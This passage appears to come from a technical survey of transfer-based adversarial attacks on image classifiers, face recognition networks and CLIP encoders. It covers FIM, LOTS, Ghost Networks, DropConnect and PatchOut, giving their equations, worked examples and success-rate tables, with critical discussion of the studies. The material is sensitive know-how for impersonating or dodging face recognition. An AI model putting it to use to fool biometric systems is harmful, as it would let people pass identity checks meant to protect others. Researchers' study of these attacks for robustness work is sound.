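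Any similarity score for a pair of networks can at best predict the average rate at which adversarial examples transfer between them. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) used one surrogate to make 100 independent adversarial examples from each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, and different perturbations of the same image fooled different sets of target networks. An attacker with a single attempt therefore depends considerably on luck.

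## Attacks on the embedding of a face recognition network

A label-level attack raises or lowers the score of a class, but the surrogate's classes seldom include the people in the photographs. Zhong and Deng therefore ran the target photograph through the surrogate with its classification layer still attached, and used the identity with the highest score as the label. They then perturbed the source photograph towards that identity. If the surrogate was trained to distinguish 10,575 celebrities and the target person is not one of them, the label is that of a lookalike.

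Even a correct label gives the attacker a slightly wrong goal. Write $z$ for the embedding, $w_j$ for the weight vector that the classification layer uses to score identity $j$, and $p_j$ for the probability of that identity. The quickest way to lower the cross-entropy loss for identity $y$ is to move $z$ in the direction

$$-\nabla_z J = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(w_y - w_j).$$

The embedding moves towards $w_y$ and away from the vectors of the rival identities, especially the most probable ones. All of these vectors belong to the surrogate's classification layer, and a network trained on other people has different vectors. The target photograph affects the direction only through the choice of $y$, although a face system will compare the result with that photograph.

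### Feature-level objectives and one step of FIM

A feature-level attack works on the distance that the face system itself computes. For impersonation, the attacker perturbs the source photograph $x^{(s)}$ to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|F(x^{(s)}+\delta) - F(x^{(t)})\big\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

For dodging, the attacker maximizes the objective instead of minimizing it, and $x^{(t)}$ is a second photograph of the same person. The attacker changes only one photograph of the pair and needs no label for either.

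The feature iterative method (FIM), which Zhong and Deng introduced in 2019, applies the gradient-sign recipe to this distance. Each step computes the two embeddings and the distance $d$ between them, then the gradient of $d$ with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x d = D_F(x)^{\top}\,\frac{F(x) - F(x^{(t)})}{d},$$

where $D_F(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding's entries with respect to the pixel values. The fraction is the direction from the target's embedding to the current one, and the matrix converts it into changes of individual pixels. FIM then moves every pixel value by one level against the gradient and clips the result:

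$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x^{(s)},\epsilon}\big\{x_N - \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x d)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x^{(s)} .$$

For dodging, the minus sign becomes a plus. (The general equations in the 2020 paper give the impersonation loss the wrong sign, which would drive the embeddings apart, but the algorithm listings are correct.) The number of steps is the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\,\epsilon$, or about 13 for a budget of 10. Because the embeddings have length one, minimising the distance, minimising its square and maximising the cosine all produce the same steps.

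In a two-pixel example, the extractor divides the pair of pixel values by its Euclidean length. The source image (28, 96) has length 100, so its embedding is (0.28, 0.96). The target photograph (100, 0) has the embedding (1, 0). The cosine between the embeddings is 0.28, so the distance is $d = \sqrt{2 - 0.56} = 1.2$, and a system with a threshold of 1.1 rejects the pair. Raising the first pixel and lowering the second both reduce the distance, so the first FIM step produces (29, 95), at a distance of 1.19. After nine steps the distance is 1.103. The tenth step reaches (38, 86), at a distance of 1.092, and the system accepts the pair as a match. Both pixels have now changed by 10, the maximum allowed, so clipping would cancel any further step.

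Suppose that the target network multiplies the second pixel by 1.2 before it scales the pair to length one. The perturbation moves the embedding in the right direction, reducing this network's distance from 1.24 to 1.14. The attack does not count as a hit at a threshold of 1.1, though it would at 1.15. A low hit rate can therefore occur even when many perturbations transferred in part.

### Earlier attacks on inner layers

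The idea of imitating another image's internal features came from work on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) searched for an image within 10 levels of a source photograph whose activations at a given layer were as close as possible to those of a second photograph, the guide. They mainly used CaffeNet, an early convolutional classifier, and its layer FC7, just before the class scores. In a test with 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's label and gave it the guide's in 95% of cases, although the optimisation did not use labels.

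Layers closer to the image were harder to manipulate. With the same budget, the distance to the guide fell to 12% of its original value at FC7 but only to 66% at the second convolutional layer. Linear approximation worked much less well than it does for label-level attacks. When Sabour's group replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, the distance to the guide never fell below 80% of its original value. To reach a particular point in feature space, an attacker apparently has to recompute the gradient along the way.

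Such attacks can succeed on a surrogate that has had no training. In a control experiment, the group gave CaffeNet random weights, chosen so that the weight vectors within a layer were perpendicular, and the distance at FC7 again fell to 12%. With plain random weights, it fell to 26%. An attacker therefore can't infer from success on the surrogate whether another network will respond in the same way.

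Transfer was incomplete. On average, other networks misclassified 54% of the images made on one network, but they usually did not give them the guide's label. The selection that Sabour and colleagues describe required the guide to be classified correctly but did not require this of the source, so ordinary errors may account for part of the 54%. An impersonator needs the guide's features to transfer to other networks, and this early result gave little reason to expect that.

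*Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) claims that perturbing a network's inner-layer features improves transfer. Its Activation Attack changes the pixels so that the surrogate's activations at a chosen layer move towards those of a target image. The rationale is that the intermediate features of well-trained networks are useful for other tasks, so perturbations of those features may also work on other networks. A face network's embedding comes from an intermediate layer of the original classifier, so FIM could count as an inner-layer attack on that classifier.

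Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, applied the approach to face recognition. LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) also follows the gradient of a distance between features, but divides it by its largest absolute entry instead of taking signs, so each step changes the most influential pixel by one level and the others by less. The attack has no fixed perturbation budget and stops once the system accepts the image or after 500 steps.

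LOTS was tested on VGG Face, a network trained on 2,622 identities, with photographs of twelve people as starting points and nearly every identity as a target. A label-level version, aimed at the output probabilities of the full classifier, successfully imitated about 98.4% of the identities. A feature-level version, aimed at the target person's average embedding, imitated about 98.3% on the same classifier, and its changes were on average less visible for ten of the twelve people. Against systems that compared embeddings by distance, with thresholds set at a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, LOTS imitated every identity. A plausible reason is that the attacker only has to bring the image's embedding within a fixed distance of the target's, whereas the classifier has to score the target above 2,621 other identities.

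Rozsa and colleagues computed the gradients on the network under attack and did not test transfer. Their result is still a useful reference point because their label-level attack had correct labels. Under that condition, the label-level and feature-level attacks were almost equally effective.

### Label-level and feature-level attacks compared

To compare the effect of training data on transfer, Zhong and Deng trained the same modified ResNet-50 on four face data sets with the ordinary softmax loss, then used each network in turn as the surrogate against the other three. The data sets were CASIA-WebFace (0.49 million images of 10,575 people), VGGFace2 (3.31 million images of 9,131 people), IMDb-Face (1.7 million images of about 59,000 people) and MS-Celeb-1M (millions of images). For the 10,000 pairs, the source photographs came from MS-Celeb-1M and the target photographs from VGGFace2.

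Each cell gives the hit rate of the iterative label-level attack in per cent, followed by that of FIM.

| Surrogate trained on | Target: WebFace | Target: IMDb-Face | Target: VGGFace2 | Target: MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | – | 2.00 / 11.10 | 1.25 / 7.29 | 1.17 / 4.95 |
| IMDb-Face | 4.03 / 30.90 | – | 2.34 / 15.67 | 2.27 / 12.71 |
| VGGFace2 | 31.92 / 65.95 | 28.00 / 53.90 | – | 16.01 / 32.24 |
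| MS-Celeb-1M | 15.20 / 36.43 | 18.34 / 37.57 | 11.65 / 25.19 | – |

In all twelve comparisons, FIM's success rate is at least 1.9 times that of the attack it is compared with. FIM is still weak for some pairs of networks, and succeeds only about 5% of the time from the WebFace network to the MS-Celeb-1M network. Adding momentum and input diversity raises that rate to 50.22%, and adding dropout raises it further.

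Iteration usually helps here, whereas in the untargeted attacks on image classifiers I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM. From VGGFace2 to WebFace, a single feature-level step hits 23.60% of pairs and FIM hits 65.95%. Impersonation requires moving the embedding to a particular place, and one step along the initial gradient may not get it there, just as the linearised attacks on CaffeNet failed to reach their targets. The WebFace surrogate is an exception, with the single step hitting 6.11% of pairs on MS-Celeb-1M and FIM 4.95%. Running FIM on that surrogate for up to 1,500 steps instead of 13 kept reducing the distance on the surrogate but left the hit rate almost unchanged, because the extra steps only overfitted the perturbation to the surrogate.

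### Are embedding spaces more alike than label spaces?

Zhong and Deng tentatively suggest that feature-level attacks transfer better because the embedding spaces of different face networks are more alike than their label spaces. The hit rates are consistent with this explanation, but they do not measure these similarities, and the two attacks also differ in other ways.

The improvised labels are probably the most serious difference. The target photographs came from VGGFace2, so a surrogate trained on that data set may well have had a correct label for many of the people in them. Its label-level attacks are by far the strongest in the table, and FIM only about doubles their hit rate. With surrogates trained on WebFace or IMDb-Face, FIM multiplies the hit rate by 4.2 to 7.7. This suggests that much of FIM's advantage comes from the label-level attack aiming at the wrong person. The IMDb-Face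 results don't fit this explanation perfectly, because that data set has so many identities that it probably includes some of the target people too, yet its label-level attacks nearly always fail.

The scoring also favours FIM, because FIM minimises on the surrogate the same distance that determines a hit on the target network. The label-level attack instead moves the embedding towards a class weight vector, which represents a person across many photographs, and can leave it far from the embedding of the individual photograph. This could explain at least part of the twofold gap that remains for VGGFace2. A fairer test would use target people whom every surrogate had seen in training, and compare FIM aimed at a photograph with FIM aimed at the class weight vector.

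*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that pixel perturbations transferred between image classifiers, as usual, but perturbations added directly to the activations of an inner layer showed little or no transfer. Of the latter, perturbations to the first layer, the one nearest the image, transferred most often. A direction in one network's feature space therefore seems to mean little in another's, which limits the sense in which the two spaces could be similar.

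FIM does not need two networks' embeddings to share coordinates, because the attacker transfers only an image to the target, which then compares two embeddings of its own. If one network's embeddings were a rotated copy of another's, every distance would be identical and FIM would transfer perfectly, but a vector copied from one space to the other would generally point in the wrong direction. Zhong and Deng's explanation can therefore hold only if it concerns distances and how they change with the pixels, not the coordinates themselves. That version is plausible because every face network learns to place photographs of one person close together and photographs of different people far apart, and this does not require the networks to share a set of identity labels.

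### Training data, loss function and architecture

In the same results, transfer depends strongly on the direction of the attack. FIM succeeds on 65.95% of pairs from VGGFace2 to WebFace and on 7.29% in the other direction. VGGFace2 supplies the best surrogate for every target, perhaps because it has hundreds of images per person with large variations in pose and age. However, the choice of photographs also gives this surrogate an advantage unrelated to its general quality, because it may have learned the target people's faces during training and so place their embeddings more accurately.

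Zhong and Deng next varied the loss function, keeping the architecture and the training data (WebFace) fixed. The triplet loss works directly on distances, training the network to place a photograph closer to another of the same person than to one of someone else. CosFace and ArcFace keep the classification set-up but add a margin between identities, CosFace in the cosine and ArcFace in the angle. The table gives FIM's hit rates in per cent.

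| Surrogate's loss | Target: softmax | Target: triplet | Target: CosFace | Target: ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | – | 9.92 | 20.69 | 24.36 |
| Triplet | 27.17 | – | 57.82 | 61.32 |
| CosFace | 11.78 | 14.13 | – | 31.56 |
| ArcFace | 6.43 | 7.93 | 16.89 | – |

The attack from the triplet network to the ArcFace network succeeds on 61.32% of pairs, and the reverse attack on 7.93%. Averaged over the other three networks in each case, the triplet network is the best surrogate (48.8%) and the hardest target (10.7%), while the ArcFace network is the worst surrogate (10.4%) and the easiest target (39.1%).

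High sensitivity to pixel changes could explain both halves of that pattern. If small changes move a network's embedding far relative to its threshold, a transferred perturbation can succeed against it with only weak agreement between the surrogate and the target. An attacker who uses the same network as the surrogate could reduce the distance quickly along directions that other networks do not share. In classifiers, gradient size has the corresponding effect on asymmetry. The explanation for embeddings is a conjecture, because the experiment reports neither gradient sizes nor how far above each threshold the pairs started. The high hit rates against ArcFace are still a reason not to treat a loss function that improves recognition as a defence. Rozsa's group had found something similar within one network, where comparing embeddings by cosine instead of Euclidean distance made recognition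 more accurate but also easier to attack.

For the third comparison, all networks used WebFace and the softmax loss, and only the architecture varied.

| Surrogate | Target: ResNet-50 | Target: SENet-50 | Target: MobileNet | Target: Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 39.91 | 13.46 | 11.62 |
| SENet-50 | 52.13 | – | 18.49 | 15.32 |
| MobileNet | 12.92 | 12.76 | – | 4.19 |
| Inception-ResNet | 18.54 | 17.84 | 9.32 | – |

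ResNet-50 and SENet-50 use the same kind of residual block, and attacks between them succeed far more often than any others in the table. SENet adds a mechanism that reweights the channels of each layer, but the two networks evidently still share much of their vulnerability. MobileNet, a compact network for phones, is a poor surrogate for the other three. Shared architecture therefore helps attacks transfer with faces, as it does with photographs of objects, although the ResNet-50 networks in the first comparison had the same architecture and still differed enormously.

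Which difference between surrogate and target hinders transfer most depends on which network is the surrogate. The ResNet-50 trained on WebFace with the softmax loss appears in all three experiments. As the surrogate, it has an average hit rate of 7.8% against networks with different training data, 18.3% against those with a different loss and 21.7% against those with a different architecture. As the target, it is fooled by 44.4% of attacks from networks trained on other data, 15.1% from those with another loss and 27.9% from those with another architecture. A change of training data therefore looks like the greatest obstacle when this network is the surrogate and the smallest when it is the target. The attacker's choice of data set most likely matters because WebFace is small, which makes networks trained on it weak surrogates and easy targets. An attacker who doesn't know how the target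 was built would do better to look for a good surrogate than to guess at the target's design.

### General image encoders

Embedding attacks also transfer between image encoders that aren't built for face recognition. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, and many vision-language models take their image input from such an encoder. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) optimised a single perturbation, with a budget of 12, to minimise the cosine similarity between a surrogate's embeddings of each image before and after the perturbation was added. The paper tested it on nine CLIP encoders outside the surrogate pool and eight classification data sets, and measured success as the share of the original accuracy that was lost. Average success was 48.4% with one surrogate, 69.2% with a pool of 16 and 75.6%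 with a pool of 64, from which the attack picked up to 16 encoders at each step. The attack also reduced the caption score of BLIP2, a vision-language model, by 64.1% on one data set. Pushing an embedding away from its starting point resembles dodging, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an attacker could make an unseen encoder confuse two chosen images. Architecture mattered here too, as convolutional surrogates did poorly against vision transformers, while transformer surrogates could also fool convolutional encoders.

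## Dropout in a trained image classifier during the attack

Computing resources limit the size of ensemble attacks. According to Li and colleagues, competition entries generally combined at most ten networks. Their method, Ghost Networks, appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at the AAAI conference in 2020. It makes small random changes to the inner activations or skip connections of one trained classifier. Each altered version is a ghost network. The attacker generates these versions as needed during the attack, without training or storing them.

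### Masks in every block

In the dropout version, a mask precedes every block of the network. Write $h_l$ for the activations that enter block $l$, $f_l$ for the block's function and $q$ for the drop rate. The ghost network computes

$$h_{l+1} = f_l\!\left(\frac{r_l \odot h_l}{1-q}\right), \qquad r_{l,i} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-q).$$

The rescaling preserves the average input to each block, but the average output can still shift a little, because the blocks are not linear.

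The backward pass uses the same masks as the forward pass. A dropped unit sends nothing forward and no gradient back, so the attack step leaves out any effect the pixels have on the loss through that unit. If a pixel affects the loss through three units, which contribute 5, −3 and −1 to its gradient, the total is 1 and a gradient-sign attack raises the pixel. If the mask drops the first unit, the remaining contributions total −4 and the attack lowers the pixel instead.

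Some classifiers already contain a dropout layer from their training, typically just before the final classification layer. Li and colleagues report that the simpler option of leaving this layer on during the attack did not help transfer in their preliminary experiments, though they give no figures. A likely reason is that a mask at the end changes how the network weighs its final features but not how it computes them from the pixels. Masks in every block vary the lower layers too.

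### Scaling the skip connections

A residual network adds the input of each block to the block's result, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$. The first term is the skip connection. For networks of this kind, Li and colleagues left the individual units alone and multiplied each skip connection by a random number:

$$h_{l+1} = \lambda_l\, h_l + F_l(h_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-s,\,1+s].$$

The average of $\lambda_l$ is 1, so no rescaling is needed. One random number changes all the activations on a skip connection together. A dropout mask instead disturbs each unit separately, and many of those small disturbances cancel when the next layer adds them up.

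### Choosing the strength

Stronger randomisation makes ghost networks more varied but less accurate. The original work set the strength for each network so that accuracy on the ImageNet validation set fell by about 10%. An attacker can do this without access to the target.

The rule gave dropout rates of 0.006 for Inception-v3 and 0.012 for Inception-v4. Training commonly uses rates as high as 0.5, but these classifiers had not been trained to tolerate dropout masks throughout their inner layers. Even the small rates cause noticeable noise. At drop rate $q$, the standard deviation of a unit with activation $h$ is $h\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ after rescaling, which is about 8% of the activation for Inception-v3 and 11% for Inception-v4. This noise accumulates from block to block.

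For the skip connections, $s$ was 0.22 for ResNet-50, 0.16 for ResNet-101, 0.12 for ResNet-152 and 0.08 for Inception-ResNet-v2. Deeper ResNets tolerate less because the factors multiply. A signal that passes through the skip connections of $L$ blocks arrives multiplied by $\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_L$, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of

$$\left(1+\frac{s^2}{3}\right)^{L} - 1 .$$

The three ResNets have 16, 33 and 50 blocks, so the standard deviations of the products are about 0.54, 0.57 and 0.52. The accuracy rule therefore gave almost the same accumulated noise in all three.

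### One ghost network per step

With ten ghost networks and ten steps, a standard ensemble attack takes 100 gradient computations. The longitudinal ensemble uses a different ghost network at each step instead and needs only ten, as many as an ordinary I-FGSM attack. At each step the attacker

1. draws new masks or new skip factors for the whole network;
2. computes the loss of the current image on the resulting ghost network, and its gradient with respect to the pixels;
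3. moves each pixel value by the sign of that gradient, clips the image to the budget and discards the ghost network.

In I-FGSM, each ghost network then moves each pixel one step up or down, and the pixel's final value depends on how many steps went in each direction. Momentum combines the networks' gradients more directly. With a decay factor of 1, the running total at the tenth step is the sum of normalised gradients from ten different networks, each computed at a slightly different image.

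### Success rates with one trained network

Li and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 8 and ten steps. They used six ordinary classifiers in turn as the surrogate. Each figure is the average attack success rate, in per cent, on the other eight test networks, three of which were adversarially trained. The number before the slash is for I-FGSM, and the one after it is for MI-FGSM.

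| Surrogate | Unaltered network | One fixed ghost | Ten ghosts, one per step | Same ten ghosts at every step | 100 ghosts, ten new ones per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Relative cost* | *1* | *1* | *1* | *10* | *10* |
| Inception-v3 (dropout) | 5.3 / 13.7 | 1.7 / 5.6 | 6.3 / 17.6 | 6.3 / 17.9 | 12.3 / 28.3 |
| Inception-v4 (dropout) | 7.3 / 18.4 | 1.9 / 7.2 | 10.0 / 22.4 | 9.3 / 25.6 | 19.4 / 37.4 |
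| ResNet-50 (skip) | 16.3 / 29.4 | 8.4 / 17.4 | 23.4 / 39.4 | 28.8 / 44.5 | 35.9 / 50.6 |
| ResNet-101 (skip) | 17.8 / 31.3 | 6.1 / 19.9 | 23.7 / 40.1 | 29.9 / 43.2 | 35.9 / 51.4 |
| ResNet-152 (skip) | 16.7 / 29.6 | 6.4 / 17.9 | 21.1 / 38.0 | 25.6 / 41.9 | 60.1 / 64.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 (skip) | 8.3 / 20.0 | 5.7 / 15.2 | 11.2 / 26.8 | 13.1 / 30.4 | 14.6 / 33.3 |

A single fixed ghost network is a worse surrogate than its base network in all twelve comparisons, and on Inception-v3 the I-FGSM success rate falls by two thirds. The original explanation is that a ghost network represents images less well than the base network. Ten ghost networks used in turn beat the base network in all twelve comparisons, although they are just as inaccurate as the single one, so the benefit must come from changing the network between steps.

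Dropout was used only on the two Inception networks. Without momentum, it adds just 1.0 percentage point to the success rate for Inception-v3 and 2.7 for Inception-v4, while random skip scaling adds 7.1 points on ResNet-50. The gap looks smaller in relative terms because the Inception networks are weak surrogates. With momentum, dropout raises their success rates by a relative 28% and 22%, compared with 28% to 34% for skip scaling on the four residual networks. No surrogate was tested with both methods, so the results cannot show which one works better.

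Momentum alone helps far more than dropout alone for the same compute. It raises the Inception-v3 result from 5.3% to 13.7%, while ten dropout masks without momentum raise it to 6.3%. Using both raises it to 17.6%.

Extra computation helps mainly if it brings in new masks. For I-FGSM on the Inception networks, attacking the same ten ghosts at every step takes ten times as much computation as using them in turn and gives no better results. Drawing ten new ghosts at each step takes the same extra computation but roughly doubles the success rate. Part of the last column's advantage may not come from the masks, because there is no comparison with an unaltered network that uses ten times the computation in some other way, such as averaging gradients over neighbouring images. The 60.1% for ResNet-152 is also very different from the results for the other ResNets, and nothing in the method explains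 it.

### Ghost networks and separately trained networks

An ensemble of ghost networks would be of little use if they all behaved alike. To measure their diversity, Li and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks separately and made three ghost networks from one of them by scaling its skip connections. For every pair they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $X$ and $Y$ are the class probabilities that two networks give for the same image, and $Z$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

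$$\mathrm{JSD}(X\|Y) = \tfrac12 D(X\|Z) + \tfrac12 D(Y\|Z), \qquad D(X\|Z) = \sum_k X_k \log\frac{X_k}{Z_k}.$$

It is zero if the networks agree exactly and $\log 2$ if they put all their probability on different classes. On average over the validation set, the ghost networks differed from one another about as much as the separately trained ones did, or more.

This is weak evidence that ghosts can replace trained networks in an attack. Random changes can make networks disagree just by making them less accurate, and networks that disagree about ordinary photographs don't necessarily have different gradients. The measurement also leaves out dropout. Comparing attacks directly is more informative, and the success rates below allow this for the same three ResNet-50 networks. They are averages over all nine test networks, including the ResNet-50 under attack, so they are higher than those in the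 previous table.

| Attacked at each step | Trained networks needed | Different networks over the attack | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unaltered network | 1 | 1 | 25.5 | 37.2 |
| Three fixed ghosts | 1 | 3 | 28.9 | 37.2 |
| Three unaltered networks | 3 | 3 | 33.6 | 46.8 |
| Three new ghosts | 1 | 30 | 38.3 | 52.5 |
| Three new ghosts | 3 | 30 | 41.1 | 54.3 |

Separately trained networks work better than an equal number of ghosts. With momentum, three trained networks reach 46.8%, while three fixed ghosts of one network reach only 37.2%, no more than the unaltered network alone. But thirty ghosts of one trained network reach 52.5% with the same amount of computation during the attack as the three trained networks. Basing the thirty ghosts on three trained networks instead of one adds less than three percentage points.

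These networks all share one architecture, so an attacker may gain more from an ensemble of different designs. Ghosts also helped with such an ensemble in an experiment that used five of the six ordinary classifiers as surrogates and tested the attack on the sixth. The ghost version applied dropout to the Inception surrogates and skip scaling to the residual ones. With I-FGSM, ghosts raised the success rate on the omitted network from 59.98% to 73.18% when it was Inception-v3 and from 50.86% to 67.84% when it was Inception-v4. With MI-FGSM and ResNet-50 omitted, the rate rose from 79.32% to 87.14%.

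The last test reproduced the attack that won the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial competition, a momentum attack by Dong's group on an ensemble of eight networks. Adding ghost networks raised its average success against the competition's three best defences from 33.57% to 39.59%. Nearly all the gain came from two defences, while success against the third rose only from 13.60% to 14.80%.

### Later tests of Ghost Networks

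Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, tested the idea on targeted attacks. They reimplemented skip scaling, without dropout, on a ResNet-50 and added it to a baseline that combined momentum, input diversity and translation invariance (smoothing the gradient so that the perturbation tolerates small shifts of the image). The budget was 16 and the attack took 400 steps. Their own method, RAP, first shifts the image to the nearby point where the attack is weakest and computes the gradient there, so that the final perturbation does not depend on one exact position. The version in the table starts these shifts after 100 steps. By their formula, it needs 2,800 gradient computations per image instead of 400.

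| Targeted attack on ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 | 400 |
| With skip scaling | 85.9 | 80.7 | 24.9 | 400 |
| With RAP | 88.5 | 81.5 | 33.2 | 2,800 |
| With both | 89.6 | 87.7 | 49.7 | 2,800 |

Skip scaling more than doubles the success rate on Inception-v3, and on the other two targets it almost matches an attack that uses seven times the computation. On Inception-v3, combining the two methods works much better than either alone. These results are good independent support for skip scaling but provide no evidence about dropout.

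Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *A Simple DropConnect Approach to Transfer-based Targeted Attack*, where they describe Ghost Networks as much weaker than their own method. In a later version of the paper, a baseline with a variant of input diversity reached 42.0% for ResNet-50, averaged over 16 test networks, while Ghost Networks with the same variant reached 29.7%. The test networks differ from those of Qin and colleagues, but that hardly explains why the same modification would help in one study and hurt in the other. An implementation difference, perhaps in the strength of the scaling, seems more likely.

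In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Ghost Networks has the lowest average of the ensemble attacks compared, at 43.9% over eight ordinary networks and five defences. The others average between 58.8% and 74.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of such self-made ensembles largely to a lack of diversity among their members. This explanation contradicts the conclusion from the Jensen–Shannon measurement.

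The ranking is probably unfair, because the benchmark most likely ran Ghost Networks on ResNet-50 alone. This is an inference from the success rates. According to the benchmark, every attack in that comparison used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together as surrogates. The simple ensemble attack fools each of the four on at least 99.4% of images. Ghost Networks fools ResNet-50 on 99.3%, but VGG-16 on only 77.4%, MobileNet-v2 on 70.6% and Inception-v3 on 51.6%. An attack with access to the gradients of those last three networks would be unlikely to fail on them so often.

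If it is right, the proper comparison is with other attacks on ResNet-50. The table below includes two related attacks. MUP masks the weights that seem least important to the surrogate, and FAUG adds random noise to the surrogate's inner feature maps. The last column is the average over all eight networks and five defences.

| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Average |
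|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 38.3 |
| Ghost Networks | 77.4 | 70.6 | 51.6 | 18.2 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 9.9 | 43.9 |
| MUP | 76.5 | 71.0 | 53.3 | 18.5 | 32.3 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 46.6 |
| FAUG | 69.5 | 66.4 | 56.5 | 26.1 | 38.9 | 47.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 71.0 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 49.6 |

Ghost Networks improves on MI-FGSM by 3.7 to 19.5 points for every unseen network except Swin. The Swin figure looks like a mistake, since every other attack in the table fools Swin about as often as it fools Visformer. If a digit went missing and the true value is 39.9%, the average for Ghost Networks would be 46.2% instead of 43.9%, about the same as for MUP.

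Even with that correction, Ghost Networks would be a modest method by 2026 standards. It does better than input diversity, an older and simpler technique, on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, but worse on Inception-v3 and all four transformers. The benchmark did not test combinations of attacks from different categories, so it does not measure how much ghost networks would add to input diversity. It also describes the method as using both dropout and skip perturbation, and does not separate their effects.

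### Dropping weights instead of units

Dropout removes a unit's influence on everything in the next layer. DropConnect, originally another training technique, removes individual connections. Su and colleagues applied it to trained surrogates, on the hypothesis that the pixels of a perturbation come to depend too closely on one another. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ and bias $b$, they use

$$\tilde W = M \odot W, \qquad \tilde b = m \odot b,$$

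where each entry of the masks $M$ and $m$ is 0 with probability $q$ and 1 otherwise. (Their first version prints the opposite convention, under which a setting of 0.05 would delete 95% of the weights, but the reported behaviour and the later version's appendix show that 0.05 is the drop rate.) The final layer of ResNet-50 connects 2,048 units to 1,000 classes. A dropout mask for that layer contains 2,048 random choices, and a DropConnect mask for its weights more than two million. The surviving weights are not rescaled.

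The attack masks linear and normalisation layers, drawing new masks for every gradient computation. It averages five gradients at each step, then takes an ordinary momentum step. The budget is 16, the step size is 2, and the attack runs for up to 1,000 steps, so a single image can require 5,000 gradient computations. Each of the other methods in the main comparison also used five gradient computations per step.

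The following targeted success rates are for attacks crafted on ResNet-50 and tested on five transformers and CLIP. Clean feature mixup, the strongest competing method, mixes the internal features of unperturbed images into those of the image being attacked.

| Attack | ViT | LeViT | ConViT | Twins | PiT | CLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input diversity (resized) | 2.8 | 24.0 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
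| MUP | 7.0 | 48.3 | 8.2 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 3.6 | 20.7 |
| Clean feature mixup | 17.3 | 65.8 | 14.6 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 7.9 | 32.2 |
| DropConnect | 34.5 | 76.7 | 27.1 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 15.7 | 45.2 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ViT as the target, DropConnect succeeds twice as often as the next-best method. The gains are similar with other surrogates. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DropConnect's success rate averages 64.9% on nine other convolutional networks, compared with 50.1% for clean feature mixup.

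The success rate depends strongly on which layers of ResNet-50 are masked. Averaged over 16 test networks, including the surrogate, it is 72.1% with only the normalisation layers masked, 65.1% with only the convolutional layers masked, and 41.1% with only the linear layer masked. The later version reports a similar rate, 42.0%, for the baseline with no masks. ResNet-50 has just one linear layer, at the end, so the linear-layer result agrees with the finding that switching on an existing dropout layer at the end of a classifier does not help.

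The success with normalisation layers also makes it harder to separate the effect of dropping weights from that of dropping units. A normalisation layer in ResNet-50 multiplies each channel, the map of activations for one feature, by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$. If the mask sets $\gamma$ to zero, the entire channel becomes constant. Most of the benefit on this network therefore comes from something close to switching off whole channels at random. The study did not test ordinary dropout in every block of the same surrogate, and its Ghost Networks comparison used only skip connections, so it does not establish that dropping weights is better than dropping units.

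The best drop rate for ResNet-50 was 0.05. As the rate rose from 0.01 to 0.09, the masked versions differed more from one another and became less accurate, and attack success rose and then fell. Any rate between 0.03 and 0.07 beat the rival methods by more than two points. The other surrogates used lower rates: 0.04 for DenseNet-121, 0.03 for CLIP, 0.02 for Inception-v3 and 0.01 for ViT. The ResNet-50 rate appears to have been chosen by comparing results on the same networks used in the final evaluation. An attacker with transfer-only access could not do this, but it is a minor concern for ResNet-50 because a wide range of rates works well.

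Choosing the dropped parameters at random is important. In the later version, deliberately masking the most important 1% of parameters reduced the success rate to 0.2%. Masking only the top 0.001% gave a rate of 38.9%, close to the baseline. An attack at a drop rate of 0.05 presumably works because most of the parameters it removes matter little individually and the few important ones return at the next draw.

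DropConnect has only a small practical advantage over clean feature mixup in two settings. In untargeted attacks at a budget of 16, clean feature mixup already succeeds on 98.2% of images on average, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Masking is also less useful to an attacker who has several surrogates. With five instead of one, DropConnect's lead in targeted attacks on six transformer-based networks shrinks from about 13 points to less than three, with success rates of 63.3% for DropConnect and 60.7% for clean feature mixup.

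### Patches, attention heads and weights in vision transformers

With a vision transformer, an attack can drop other things, including image patches, of which a typical ViT has 196. The PatchOut attack removes the perturbation from several randomly chosen patches when computing each step. If $P$ is a mask that is constant within every patch, the surrogate receives $x + P \odot \delta$ instead of $x + \delta$. The network does not change, so the method is more like input diversity than ghost networks. It favors perturbations that still work when parts of them are missing.

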